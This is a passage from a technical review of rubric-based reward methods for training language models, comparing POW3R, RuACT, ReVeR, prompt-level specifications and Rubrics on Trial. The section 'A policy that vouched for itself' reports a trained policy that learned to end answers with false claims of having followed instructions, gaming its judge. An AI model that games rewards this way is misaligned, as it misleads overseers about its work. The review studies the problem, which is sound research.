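The changes that GPT-4.1 made to the health rubrics provide some evidence on narrowing. Of the changes that broadened a criterion to accept several approaches, 55.6% came from good pairs and 44.4% from great pairs. Changes that split a criterion into parts or set stricter limits came more often from great pairs. The differences are modest, but they suggest that comparing excellent answers makes a rubric more demanding without making it more tolerant. The general prompts were unlikely to reveal any harm from this, because the researchers had excluded creative writing and other questions with several good answers.

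The basic method was later the strongest baseline in *Rubrics on Trial* (2026). *QUBRIC* (2026) instead compares a stronger teacher's responses with the policy's own, which should direct the generator to things the teacher does and the policy doesn't.

### Keeping the criteria and changing their weights

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents POW3R, a method from the AI data company Scale AI that keeps every criterion in a human-written rubric. POW3R separates how much a criterion matters in the final answer from how much the policy can currently learn from it.

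The team first sampled responses from two models to 1,300 prompts. They found that 20 to 33% of criteria were unmet (every response in the group missed them) and another 17 to 26% were saturated (every response met them). Together, these constant criteria held 45 to 51% of the weight. About half of the most heavily weighted criteria were also constant, so a criterion's importance did not predict its usefulness.

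After each pass through the training data, POW3R calculates how much the verdicts on each criterion varied. A criterion gains weight if its verdicts varied more than the average for its category (such as completeness or truthfulness) and loses weight if they varied less. The weights change gradually and stay between 0.67 and 1.5 times the values people gave them. Each category keeps the same share of the reward, and the final evaluation uses the original weights.

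Suppose the rubric for the note to the upstairs neighbour has a content category with three equally weighted criteria: civility, a way to reply and a time for quiet. A style category has just one, brevity. Every draft is civil, none leaves a way to reply, and half meet each of the other two. If this pattern continues, the weights settle as follows:

| Criterion | Share of reward at first | Share after adjustment |
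|---|---|---|
| Civil tone | 17% | 12% |
| Way to reply | 17% | 12% |
| Names a time | 17% | 26% |
| Brief | 50% | 50% |

The first draft to include a phone number earns credit immediately, because the rubric still has that criterion at most of its original weight. A draft that turns hostile also loses credit immediately.

Lowering the weight of constant criteria doesn't help by itself, because GRPO already cancels them when it computes advantages. Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R spreads the rewards 25 to 37% wider, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes any uniform widening. Changing the balance among the criteria that do vary can help. In the example, naming a time goes from counting a third as much as brevity to counting about half as much as brevity.

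The researchers trained three policies on tasks with images and three on HealthBench, and averaged three runs of each. They compared POW3R with the usual fixed weights and with fixed weights that give each category an equal share. The table shows the average rubric score on the test prompts.

| Policy and task | Before training | Fixed weights | Equal categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, images | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
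| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, images | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HealthBench | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R beat fixed weights by an average of 2.2 points. About 1 point of that came from giving the categories equal weight, and the other 1.2 came from adjusting weights to the policy's responses.

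POW3R did best in 24 of 30 comparisons: all six of average rubric scores, four of six of how often a response met every required criterion, and 14 of 18 on other image benchmarks.

Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R reached the same scores as two fixed-weight methods in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The published figures come from Qwen3-VL-4B on image tasks, though the researchers describe the speed-ups in other settings as comparable. They tested the policy only every 83 steps. The fourfold figure compares POW3R with the slower fixed-weight method, but POW3R needed only 2 to 3.5 times fewer steps than whichever method was faster at each score.

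Other researchers have found smaller benefits. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, a newer method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8, so POW3R was about 0.9 points ahead of ordinary GRPO. *RuACT* tested a simplified version of the idea and found that it raised the average score by 0.2 points for one model and 0.8 for another.

POW3R protects requirements that don't currently distinguish between responses, but it can also give a criterion more weight because of a judge's mistake. If all 16 responses miss a criterion and the judge wrongly passes one, the standard deviation of the verdicts is 0.24, almost half the maximum. If the judge correctly fails all 16, the criterion provides no training signal, whatever its weight.

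### Teaching the policy to meet an unmet criterion

*RuACT* uses another way to teach a model criteria that its responses don't meet. The researchers took 100 cases in which all eight of Qwen3-4B's responses missed a criterion, then added the text of that criterion to the prompt. The share of responses that met it rose from 1.13% to 91.25%, compared with only 3.38% when they added generic instructions. The model was usually able to meet the criterion but rarely did so unless the prompt stated it.

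The 91% figure probably overstates what the model already knew. The criteria came from Gunjal and colleagues' reference-conditioned medical rubrics, and some of them contain the answer. One requires the response to identify a disease's inheritance pattern as X-linked recessive, so a model that reads the criterion can repeat the answer without having known it.

RuACT uses the same trick during training:

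1. For each prompt, the system selects up to three unmet criteria with the largest weights and adds them to the prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the policy answers this longer prompt.
3. If the guided answer gets a higher total reward than all eight ordinary answers, the teaching goes ahead. If not, the system skips it.
4. The system takes the best ordinary answer and, at each point in the text, compares what the frozen copy and the policy would write next. Only the copy sees the criteria. Training moves the policy's predictions towards the copy's.

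The policy learns to act on the criteria without having them in its prompt. Step 3 prevents it from learning to satisfy a missing criterion at the expense of others. Of the guided answers, 44.86% passed this check. A version of RuACT that used only the teaching step scored 38.57% on HealthBench with the check and 37.45% without it.

Xia and colleagues had already used unmet criteria to guide a teacher in this way. *RISE-RL* (2026) ranks criteria for guidance by multiplying each criterion's weight by the number of responses that miss it. With eight responses, a criterion of weight 3 that seven miss scores 21 and takes priority over a criterion of weight 2 that all eight miss, which scores 16. This lets the system teach important habits that appear in only a few responses.

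The *RuACT* team tested whether the model retained what it learned, using 931 criteria that were initially unmet. After training, they sampled eight responses per prompt without guidance and counted a criterion as met if at least one response met it. Ordinary GRPO met 35.02% of the criteria, training with the teaching step met 38.78%, and the full system met 42.86%. Much of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training, even though these criteria initially gave it no signal, and most of the criteria remained unmet. The full system outperformed GRPO by 5.5 points on criteria that the original model could meet when told to, and by 1.1 points on the rest.

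### Splitting criteria that every response meets

The full system also deals with saturated criteria, which are a common reason for training to stall. Chen and colleagues looked at groups in which all responses had the same reward. Every response scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of these groups and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%, so the responses usually tied because they met the rubric rather than because it was too hard.

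RuACT splits a saturated criterion into more detailed "child" criteria. A language model proposes them using only the prompt and the original criterion, and the system then keeps up to three on which the current responses differ. The original criterion keeps half its weight and the children share the other half, so the added detail doesn't increase the total weight of that part of the rubric. Because the system uses the responses only to choose among proposals, a child criterion can require something that a generator comparing responses might have missed. But the system still discards a child that no response meets.

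One prompt asks which muscles a person uses to breathe out. All eight responses explained that the abdominal muscles contract. The system kept three narrower criteria about particular muscles. Two responses met the first, and four met each of the other two.

Some of those verdicts look inconsistent. Two responses contained almost the same statement, that the internal oblique muscles help to compress the abdomen, yet the judge passed one and failed the other. Because the system keeps criteria that some responses pass and others fail, it also tends to keep those that the judge applies inconsistently.

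The researchers checked whether the child criteria measured quality by scoring 300 new groups of responses. The ranking of responses agreed with an independent judge 60.77% of the time with the child criteria, compared with 57.74% without them. Shuffling the child criteria separated slightly more pairs of responses but lowered agreement to 53.62%. The unshuffled criteria therefore added some information about quality, despite the noise.

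The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The first and third benchmarks use test questions from Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science datasets.

| Training method | Medicine | HealthBench | Science | ResearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 53.55 | 37.62 | 70.08 | 64.82 | 56.52 |
| Changing weights | 55.34 | 38.46 | 70.28 | 65.02 | 57.28 |
| Teaching unmet criteria | 55.15 | 38.57 | 70.53 | 66.12 | 57.59 |
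| Splitting saturated criteria | 55.50 | 38.77 | 70.47 | 64.62 | 57.34 |
| Full RuACT | 56.34 | 40.12 | 70.59 | 69.44 | 59.12 |

RuACT raised the average by 2.6 points, and a second judge found a similar gain. Nearly half of the gain came from ResearchQA, where the two parts together did much better than either alone. Each method used the same random seed, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between runs. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average rose from 45.04 to 47.17, although the teaching step alone lowered the HealthBench score. RuACT needs extra computation for the guided answers and child criteria, but the comparison matched the methods only on the number of training steps.

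A policy can learn to meet every criterion in the rubric and still give bad advice if no criterion covers the mistake. In the inheritance example, a response from the RuACT policy met all ten criteria but recommended giving the patient orotic acid, which the question described as already greatly elevated.

### Requirements that strong responses also miss

A generator could in principle supply such requirements from its own knowledge, not from a response. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models do this. Three models wrote rubrics for 105 HealthBench conversations from the prompt alone. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each prompt, then edited its answer as little as possible to meet every generated criterion. The score was the number of physicians' criteria that the edit newly met, minus the number it broke, divided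 by the number the first answer had missed. If an answer missed four of the physicians' criteria before editing and three afterwards, the score would be 1/4.

The edits brought no improvement with rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B. Only rubrics from Claude Opus 5 produced a statistically significant gain, of about 11%. These rubrics had scored moderately well on the usual measures, such as how closely their criteria resembled the physicians'. They also helped detect worse answers. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail the generated criteria, the physicians' scores fell substantially.

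So a prompt-only rubric may cover what a strong model already does well and still omit most of what it gets wrong. This is a problem for all three methods here, because GPT-4.1's comparisons start from a prompt-only rubric, and POW3R and RuACT's teaching step can use only criteria that someone has already written. Rubrics refined with strong answers might do better, but Skalnes and colleagues didn't test them. Their method would suit that test well, because it counts the physicians' requirements that a strong answer misses even when it meets the whole rubric.

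## Rubrics written before any response exists: ReVeR and prompt-level specifications

Prompt-only rubrics can omit much of what a strong model gets wrong, as the test with physicians' criteria showed. Two systems from 2026 still generate rubrics without showing the generator any responses. Liu and Wang released ReVeR in October as an alternative to rubrics drawn from responses. The other, from May, writes each prompt's rubric before training and never changes it.

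### The case for keeping responses out

Liu and Wang worry that rubrics drawn from responses miss whatever all of the responses do or none of them do, and that a generator trained on such rubrics will make the same omissions.

Their main target is a system they had helped to build. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and asked it for criteria that capture why the preferred response was better. They discarded rubrics that led the model to predict the wrong preference, and trained a small rubric generator on the rest. This generator and a judge make up the reward model Rubric-RM. A successor, Rubric-ARM, uses reinforcement learning to train the generator and judge in alternation.

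It isn't clear that Rubric-RM is a case of inherited bias. Liu and Wang describe its trained generator as working from the instruction alone, and the training formula in *OpenRubrics* matches that description. But in the formula for using the finished model, the generator also receives both responses. If it does, any bias could come directly from them.

### From the task to the criteria

Before writing a rubric, ReVeR's generator works out what the user wants to receive, which requirements are explicit and how binding they are, what a competent reader would expect even if the prompt doesn't mention it, and how a response could look relevant but still fail. It then writes about five criteria and labels each one as a hard rule or a principle.

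A hard rule is an explicit requirement that a response must meet, and the judge scores it 0 or 1. A principle is a quality that a response can have to a greater or lesser degree, and the judge scores it from 0 to 100. If a response meets $h$ hard rules and its scores on the principles average $m$, its total is

$$S=h+\frac{m}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so principles affect the ranking only among responses that meet the same number of hard rules. A response that meets three hard rules and averages 10 on its principles scores 3 + 10/101, or about 3.10. One that meets two hard rules and has a perfect average on its principles scores 2.99.

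For the note to the upstairs neighbour, the hard rules might be that the text is a note to the neighbour and that it asks for less noise. Civility would probably be a principle, because the user didn't state it. Almost any draft would meet both hard rules, so civility would usually help decide the ranking. But a hostile note that met both rules would rank above a polite note that met only one of them.

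The generator's prompt sets five tests for keeping a criterion:

- Grounding: a competent evaluator could derive it from the instruction, its context or the type of task.
- Generality: good responses that differ in substance could all meet it.
- Counterfactual validity: it would still be useful for grading responses not yet seen.
- Discriminative value: it describes a real condition of success or failure, not a generic quality that rarely matters.
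- Minimality: it is necessary, doesn't repeat another criterion and is no broader than it needs to be.

"Leaves a phone number" fails the generality test because the coffee invitation is also a good answer. Civility passes all five tests, even if every draft so far has been civil. "Gives a way to reply" accepts both the phone number and the invitation, but the instruction doesn't ask for it, so a strict generator might drop it as ungrounded. The tests are therefore better at keeping rubrics open to valid alternatives than at retaining requirements that people notice only after reading a few attempts. Liu and Wang don't report what the rubrics look like without the tests, so the tests' effect is unknown.

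### Training data from a teacher that hadn't seen the responses

The teacher, a larger model called DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote each training rubric from the instruction alone, then used it to score a preferred and a rejected response separately, without being told which was which. Liu and Wang kept the example only if the preferred response scored higher. They call this label-blind distillation.

Of 41,388 examples, 30,310 (73.2%) passed. The wrong response scored higher in about three quarters of the rejected examples, and the two responses tied in about a fifth. The rest had invalid outputs.

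The preference labels therefore never changed a rubric, but they did decide which rubrics the smaller generator learned from. A good rubric would fail this check if both responses met it equally well. The labels' influence is probably weak, because ties made up only 5.2% of all examples and the teacher wrote just one rubric per example, so the check couldn't choose among several candidates the one that best separated the two responses. *OpenRubrics* also filtered its rubrics by preference label, but its teacher read the responses before writing them.

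ReVeR's judge learned from the same teacher. The judge grades one response at a time and can run up to three short Python programs, for example to count words or check capital letters. The generator and the judge both started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

### Where ReVeR ranks responses better

Liu and Wang tested preference accuracy on eleven sets of responses. Four cover instruction following, and the table averages these separately from the other seven, which cover chat, knowledge and reasoning.

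| Reward model | Instruction following (%) | Other sets (%) | All eleven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B | 55.1 | 69.0 | 63.9 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 57.3 | 71.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained, with ReVeR's method | 53.0 | 59.2 | 57.0 |
| ReVeR | 66.9 | 68.8 | 68.1 |

ReVeR has the highest average of these models, although it is half the size of the others. But its whole lead over Rubric-ARM comes from instruction following, where a judge that can count has the clearest advantage. On the other seven sets, Rubric-ARM is 2.7 points ahead.

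In one published example, a user asks for a college recommendation that contains the letter p at least 15 times. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM both wrote that requirement as a hard rule, but their judges chose different responses because they counted differently. One response has 16 p's and the other has 13. ReVeR's judge counted them with a program and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge tried to count by reading and chose the wrong response every time.

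In another example, the verdict does depend on the rubric. A user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. One response asks for the rate. The other assumes 3% and reports about $337,000, when the correct figure at that rate is about $291,000. Rubric-ARM's rubric requires the response to multiply an annual amount by the number of years, although the user never mentioned an annual amount, and its judge prefers the response with a number. ReVeR's rubric accepts either a request for the missing information or a stated assumption, but requires any arithmetic to be right, so it penalizes the wrong figure. We can't tell whether comparing responses contributed to Rubric-ARM's mistake, since a rubric generator could misread this prompt without seeing any responses.

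### Agreement with experts

Leaving the judge out gives a better test of the rubrics themselves. RubricBench pairs prompts with rubrics that experts wrote from the instruction alone. A model matches each generated criterion to an expert criterion with the same meaning, if there is one. Recall is the share of expert criteria that the generated rubric covers, and precision is the share of generated criteria that match an expert's. F1 combines the two.

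| Generator | Chat: recall | Chat: precision | Chat: F1 | Instructions: recall | Instructions: precision | Instructions: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B | 28.9 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 43.8 | 26.4 | 32.2 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 25.3 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 41.0 | 31.9 | 34.9 |
| ReVeR | 31.1 | 37.5 | 32.1 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR after generator training | 27.4 | 29.3 | 27.0 | 39.2 | 39.0 | 38.1 |

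ReVeR's rubrics are closest to the experts' on every measure, but the large gains are in precision. Its recall is only 2.2 and 3.4 points higher than Rubric-RM's, although the argument about response-induced bias is mainly that generators overlook requirements, which should lower recall. The older generators' main weakness seems to be writing criteria that experts wouldn't. For the college request, Rubric-ARM added criteria for clear organization, a professional tone and concision, none of which the experts had listed.

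ReVeR still misses more than two thirds of the experts' criteria for chat prompts and more than half for instruction following. A small generator may not find most of what a task requires, even when it works from the task alone.

The benchmark may favour ReVeR in two ways. Its experts worked from the instruction, as ReVeR does, so rubrics earn little credit for requirements that become apparent only in attempted answers. ReVeR's prompt also contains five worked examples based on RubricBench prompts. Liu and Wang left those prompts out of the test, but the examples could still have steered the generator towards the kind of criteria the benchmark contains.

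The generators also differ in their base model, their teacher and the instructions the teacher received, so better precision could come from the five tests or from a newer teacher. To isolate the effect of showing the teacher responses, researchers would have to ask one teacher for two rubrics per instruction, one written with the responses in view and one without, and train a copy of the same small model on each set. Liu and Wang don't report such a comparison.

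### Rewarding the generator for separating responses

Liu and Wang then trained ReVeR's generator further with GRPO. The generator wrote five rubrics for each instruction, still without reading any response. A fixed judge then used each rubric to score a preferred and a rejected response. The rubric received a reward of 1 if the preferred response scored higher and 0 if it tied or scored lower.

Average preference accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but rubric fidelity fell (last row of the table above). F1 on instruction following dropped by 8.2 points.

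Hard rules are all or nothing, so two responses often tie on them. Principles are scored from 0 to 100, so two responses almost always get different scores. The generator learned to write fewer hard rules and more principles. On instruction-following prompts, the share of hard rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5%. Criteria that disappeared included writing entirely in Spanish and using a limerick's rhyme scheme. The new principles were often generic. For example, the word "accurately" appeared in 7.2% of criteria for chat prompts, up from 1.9%.

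Even when a generator receives only the instruction, as here, responses still shape its criteria if its reward depends on telling them apart. If both responses are in Spanish, for example, a criterion requiring Spanish can't help a rubric earn its reward. For the same reason, DR Tulu deletes criteria that give every response an equal score.

The gain in accuracy may also be smaller than it looks, because the test counts a tie as an error. On RubricBench's instruction-following prompts, ties fell from 4.1% to 1.4% of pairs, while accuracy rose from 61.0% to 62.1%. If ties counted as half right, the original generator would be slightly ahead on these prompts and 1.7 points ahead on chat. Principles weren't good at choosing the better response, either. On the instruction-following prompts, the original rubrics were right 43.4% of the time when principles decided, compared with 75.8% when hard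 rules did.

*GenRubric* (2026) instead trains a generator by sampling several rubrics for a prompt, having a model write a response to fit each one, and scoring every response against every rubric. A rubric gets a higher reward if the response written from it also scores well on the others. This rewards covering what the other rubrics require rather than separating two particular responses, so a requirement to write in Spanish could still count when every response meets it. But the comparison can't reveal a requirement that all the sampled rubrics omit.

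### A policy that vouched for itself

Liu and Wang also used each reward model to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once with DPO and once with GRPO. The averages cover four benchmarks, three of which test instruction following. The last three columns show results on individual benchmarks after GRPO. The IFEval result is the average of its four scores, and the Arena-Hard result is not corrected for style.

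| Reward model | DPO average | GRPO average | IFEval | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.9 | 53.9 | 77.0 | 51.7 | 52.9 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 55.1 | 55.1 | 80.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 55.5 | 51.8 | 73.8 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| ReVeR | 57.9 | 56.6 | 81.1 | 58.7 | 52.5 |
| ReVeR after generator training | 57.4 | 57.4 | 80.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 |

ReVeR's policies have the best averages, again mainly because of instruction following. After GRPO, the original version did not improve results on Arena-Hard, a test of general conversation.

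Rubric-ARM had higher preference accuracy than the other older reward model, but GRPO training with it produced the worst policy. That policy had learned to declare that its answers followed the instructions. Of its 541 IFEval responses, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those explicitly claimed compliance. The starting model had 10 such endings and one such claim.

These additions could break the rules. For instance, a response that must be entirely in lowercase fails if the policy adds a capitalized note at the end. On MulDimIF, a benchmark of detailed constraints, the policy failed 63% of the capitalization requirements, compared with 4% before training. IFEval also has a looser score that ignores the first or last line and some formatting, and the policy scored 12 points higher on this measure.

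A judge that only reads the response may accept a false claim of compliance, but a word-counting program's result doesn't depend on such claims. This makes Rubric-ARM's judge a more likely cause than the origin of its rubrics. Rubric-RM's criteria also came from comparing responses, and its policy made only one explicit claim of compliance, though it failed 34% of the capitalization requirements. Rubric-ARM's DPO policy improved on the starting model.

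The training results can't show that rubrics written from the task are better rewards than rubrics drawn from responses, because ReVeR also differs from the older systems in other ways. It scores responses individually, while the older systems compare them in pairs, and it uses a different base model, a different teacher and a judge with tools.

The two versions of ReVeR are easier to compare because they share a judge. The version with lower rubric fidelity was 0.5 points worse with DPO and 0.8 points better with GRPO. Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, so neither difference is reliable. At least in this range, fidelity to experts' rubrics didn't predict which policy would do better.

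### Fixing the specification before training

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, also separate mechanical requirements from questions of judgment, but they do it before training starts. Their system prepares each prompt as follows:

1. A small model assigns the prompt to a broad type, such as explanation, creative writing or decision support.
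2. GPT-5 reads the prompt, with guidance for that type, and writes criteria with weights from 1 to 3.
3. Another model extracts requirements that software can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, and turns them into Python programs.

The rubric and programs stay the same throughout training. For each response, the judge marks every criterion as met, partly met or not met, worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and the rubric score $s_r$ is the weighted average. The code score $s_c$ is the share of programs that the response passes. The judge also gives the response a single holistic score, $s_g$, without using the rubric. The reward is

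$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

If the prompt has nothing for software to check, $s_c$ drops out and the denominator becomes $1+\alpha$. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 for ranking tests. During training, they lower it steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps because they expect overall quality to vary less within a group as the policy improves.

A prompt-only generator can also aim for criteria that separate responses. The instructions given to GPT-5 tell it to prioritize criteria that would still distinguish between answers when all are basically acceptable, and to limit or downweight those that every reasonable answer would meet. The generator has to predict which criteria these are. For the note to the neighbour, it might guess that every draft will be civil and leave civility out, as a generator shown four civil drafts might. ReVeR's tests focus more on what the task requires,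 whether or not current answers differ on it.

Training with this design as the reward raised the average score of four policies on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. Weng and colleagues didn't compare their rubrics with response-conditioned ones, so the result doesn't show which input is better. They did measure what the rubric contributes and what it omits.

### Missing criteria or a limit of separate verdicts

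On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a reward ranks good responses above worse ones, Weng and colleagues tried each part of the reward separately, with two different judges:

| Score | Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 66.3 | 80.0 |
| Rubric | 72.2 | 77.0 |
| Rubric and code | 73.8 | 77.8 |
| Rubric and holistic | 76.5 | 84.7 |
| All three | 78.1 | 85.1 |

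With the newer judge, the rubric alone did worse than a single overall impression, and combining the two did much better than either. Weng and colleagues suggest that separate verdicts miss how the parts of a response work together and what it trades off. A note might be civil, clear and brief but still unlikely to persuade anyone, and a list of criteria could miss that even if every verdict is right. Another explanation is that the rubrics lack some criteria. A false claim may lower the judge's rating of the whole response, but it can't lower the rubric score if no criterion covers it.

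Switching to the newer judge model raised the holistic score by 13.7 points but the rubric score by only 4.8. This fits the idea that the rubrics leave things out, since a better judge can use all its knowledge in an overall rating but may apply only the listed criteria when given a rubric. The gap could also arise if better judges are especially good at weighing the parts of a response against each other.

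The results by category suggest that the criteria are the more likely cause of the gap. With the newer judge, the rubric was 7.4 points behind the holistic score on both factuality and precise instruction following, and 6.4 behind on safety. It was slightly ahead on mathematics and almost level on focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic. A general failure to see the response as a whole would probably have hurt focus too. Replacing GPT-5 with an open model as the rubric writer lowered the rubric-only score from 77.0 to 75.0, so the choice of criteria matters at least that much.

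*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness on safety. Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy on a version of the same benchmark fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it first wrote a rubric from the prompt. With rubrics from the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, overall accuracy stayed at 57.0%, but accuracy on precise instruction following rose from 30.0% to 41.1% and accuracy on safety fell from 69.6% to 53.4%. Safety accuracy may have fallen because a rubric for a harmful request lists what a helpful answer would contain, so a refusal loses points. That would be a fault in the criteria rather than in separate grading.

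Yue and colleagues also had a model classify cases in which Qwen3-8B, using its own rubrics, had chosen the wrong response. Missing criteria accounted for 34.2% of these errors, and misaligned or rigid criteria for 24.1%. They attribute these errors to generating rubrics without seeing the responses, while Liu and Wang argue the opposite. But rubrics from Rubric-ARM, which was trained using comparisons of responses, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to only 51.6%, well below its accuracy with no rubric.

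They also criticize the list format because it has no good way to apply a criterion only under certain conditions or to compare two responses directly. They propose a written guide for each broad domain instead, which can do both. Using these guides raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 70.5%. But the guides came from cases with known correct answers, so the improvement may reflect better criteria as well as a better format.

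More direct tests of separate verdicts have mixed results. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares judges that split an answer into parts with judges that assess it as a whole when deciding whether a reference supports it. On one dataset, assessing the whole answer was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate. On another, splitting it was at least as accurate for every judge. This task is narrower than grading a letter or medical advice, so the size of the effect may not carry over. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, suggests that splitting can make it harder to notice that something is missing from a response overall.

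Adding up the verdicts also loses information, because responses with different strengths can receive the same total (*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*). But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, tried several ways of weighting and combining them, and found no consistent improvement. So if separate grading is at fault in Weng and colleagues' results, the verdicts are more likely to be the problem than the way they are combined.

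Combining the two scores may also help simply because averaging two noisy measurements reduces the noise, even if they cover the same things. When Liu and Wang had ReVeR judge each response five times and averaged the results, its preference accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.5% without any new criteria. Weng and colleagues gained 7.7 points with the newer judge and 4.3 with the older one by adding a holistic score to the rubric, and some of that gain may come from having a second measurement. They also turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning for criteria with weights of 1 or 2 but left it on for the holistic score, which could have put the rubric at a disadvantage.

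The rubric did better as a training signal than as a way to rank responses. Weng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with different parts of the reward, using the newer judge. On IFEval, the rubric and the holistic score gave nearly equal results, 64.7 and 64.6. On WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing, the rubric gave 57.9 and the holistic score 53.2. The average over three benchmarks was 47.2 with the rubric alone, 47.8 with both, and 49.9 with the code checks added. The holistic score may contribute less here because its weight falls to zero during training.

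To separate the two explanations, the same judge could be told to read the whole rubric and give one overall score based only on it. If that score ranked responses much better than the separate verdicts did, the problem would lie in the separate verdicts. If it did no better, the rubric would probably lack criteria that the judge uses when it rates responses freely. Averaging two holistic scores would show how much any second reading helps. Weng and colleagues report neither test.

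## Testing prompt-only criteria on invented responses: Rubrics on Trial

ReVeR prompts its generator to keep a criterion only if good responses that differ in substance could all meet it, but nothing checks the generator's judgment. *Rubrics on Trial*, published in July 2026 and much expanded in October, adds a check. Its method invents responses to the user's query that meet or break a proposed criterion, and keeps the criterion only if meeting it makes the responses better.

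Rubrics on Trial found that language models can't reliably tell which of two rubrics is better by reading them. It compares responses instead, because choosing the better of two responses is easier.

### One round of the test

The rubric starts empty. In each round, a language model does the following:

1. It proposes a new criterion.
2. It writes the best response it can that meets the criterion, then makes the smallest edit that breaks it.
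3. It starts again and writes the best response it can that breaks the criterion, then makes the smallest edit that meets it.
4. It compares the two responses in each pair, in both orders, without seeing the criterion.

The criterion is added to the rubric only if the response that meets it wins in both pairs. The model also checks that all four responses meet every criterion already in the rubric and rewrites any that fail, so that ideally the two responses in a pair differ only on the criterion under test.

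Instead of adding a criterion, the model can propose splitting one that combines several requirements, and each part then undergoes the same test. The model uses earlier results and the reasons for them to make later proposals. The process stops after ten rounds, or sooner if the rubric hasn't changed for five.

For the note to the upstairs neighbour, this method could identify civility as a requirement, which would be hard to spot from four civil drafts. The model would rewrite a polite note to make it rude, then separately write the most useful rude note it could and make it polite. The polite version should win both comparisons, so the rubric would include civility even if the policy had never written a rude note.

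In the October version, the model that proposes criteria also receives three pre-generated answers to the query, so its rubrics are not strictly prompt-only. However, it never receives a response from the policy or from a benchmark.

### Why one pair isn't enough

In a worked example from the paper, the question is which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime. The rubric already requires the correct option, 29. The proposed criterion would also require the response to check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps before answering.

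The first response factorizes 21, 27 and 33, then explains that 29 has no divisors except 1 and itself. The edit that breaks the criterion removes this reasoning and leaves only the answer. The judge prefers the original because it justifies the answer. The two-step requirement would enter the rubric if this were the only evidence.

But the edit removed the whole justification, not just the second step, so the comparison couldn't show which of the two mattered. The second pair separates them by keeping the justification in both responses. The strongest response that breaks the criterion explains in one sentence that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. To meet the criterion, the model spreads the same reasoning over two sentences. The judge finds the two versions equally good, so the criterion fails.

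The requirement to choose 29 passes the same test. Any response that breaks it gives a wrong answer, and correcting that answer improves the response however it is written.

The second pair could also prevent the rubric from penalising a note that offers coffee instead of a phone number. Removing the number from a note that ends "call me any time" makes that note worse. But if the strongest note without a number invites the neighbour for coffee, adding a number should make little difference, so the criterion "leaves a phone number" would fail the test.

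This protection works only if the judge recognizes that the alternative is just as good. Suppose the next criterion proposed for the prime number question were "justifies the answer". The strongest response without a justification would be the bare answer, and the judge has already preferred a justified answer to it. The criterion would probably pass, even though the user asked only which number is prime.

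### What the theorem proves

The researchers also prove a theorem that links comparisons between responses to the result of training. Let $\mu(r)$ be the average quality of the policy's responses after training on rubric $r$. Let $\hat\mu(r)$ be the average quality of those responses from the untrained policy that already meet every criterion in $r$. Under the theorem's assumptions,

$$\mu(r)=\hat\mu(r)$$

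so whichever rubric picks out better responses before training also produces the better policy.

The proof assumes that training produces a policy that always meets the rubric and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original policy $\pi$. It measures closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $S_r$ is the set of responses that meet the rubric, the closest such policy is

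$$\pi_r(y|x)=\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi(S_r|x)}\quad\text{for } y\in S_r$$

and zero for every other response. In other words, training discards the responses that fail and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Any other policy that always meets the rubric would change those relative probabilities as well, which would take it further from the original.

The effect of adding a criterion $c$ follows from this. Among responses that meet the current rubric, let $p_c$ be the share that also meet $c$, and let $\Delta_c$ be how much better those responses are, on average, than the ones that don't. Then

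$$\hat\mu(r\cup\{c\})-\hat\mu(r)=(1-p_c)\,\Delta_c$$

Suppose 20% of acceptable notes leave a way to reply and have an average quality of 0.8, while the other 80% average 0.6. The overall average is 0.64. Requiring a way to reply raises it to 0.8. The gain of 0.16 is the share of notes without a way to reply (0.8) times the difference in average quality between the two groups (0.2).

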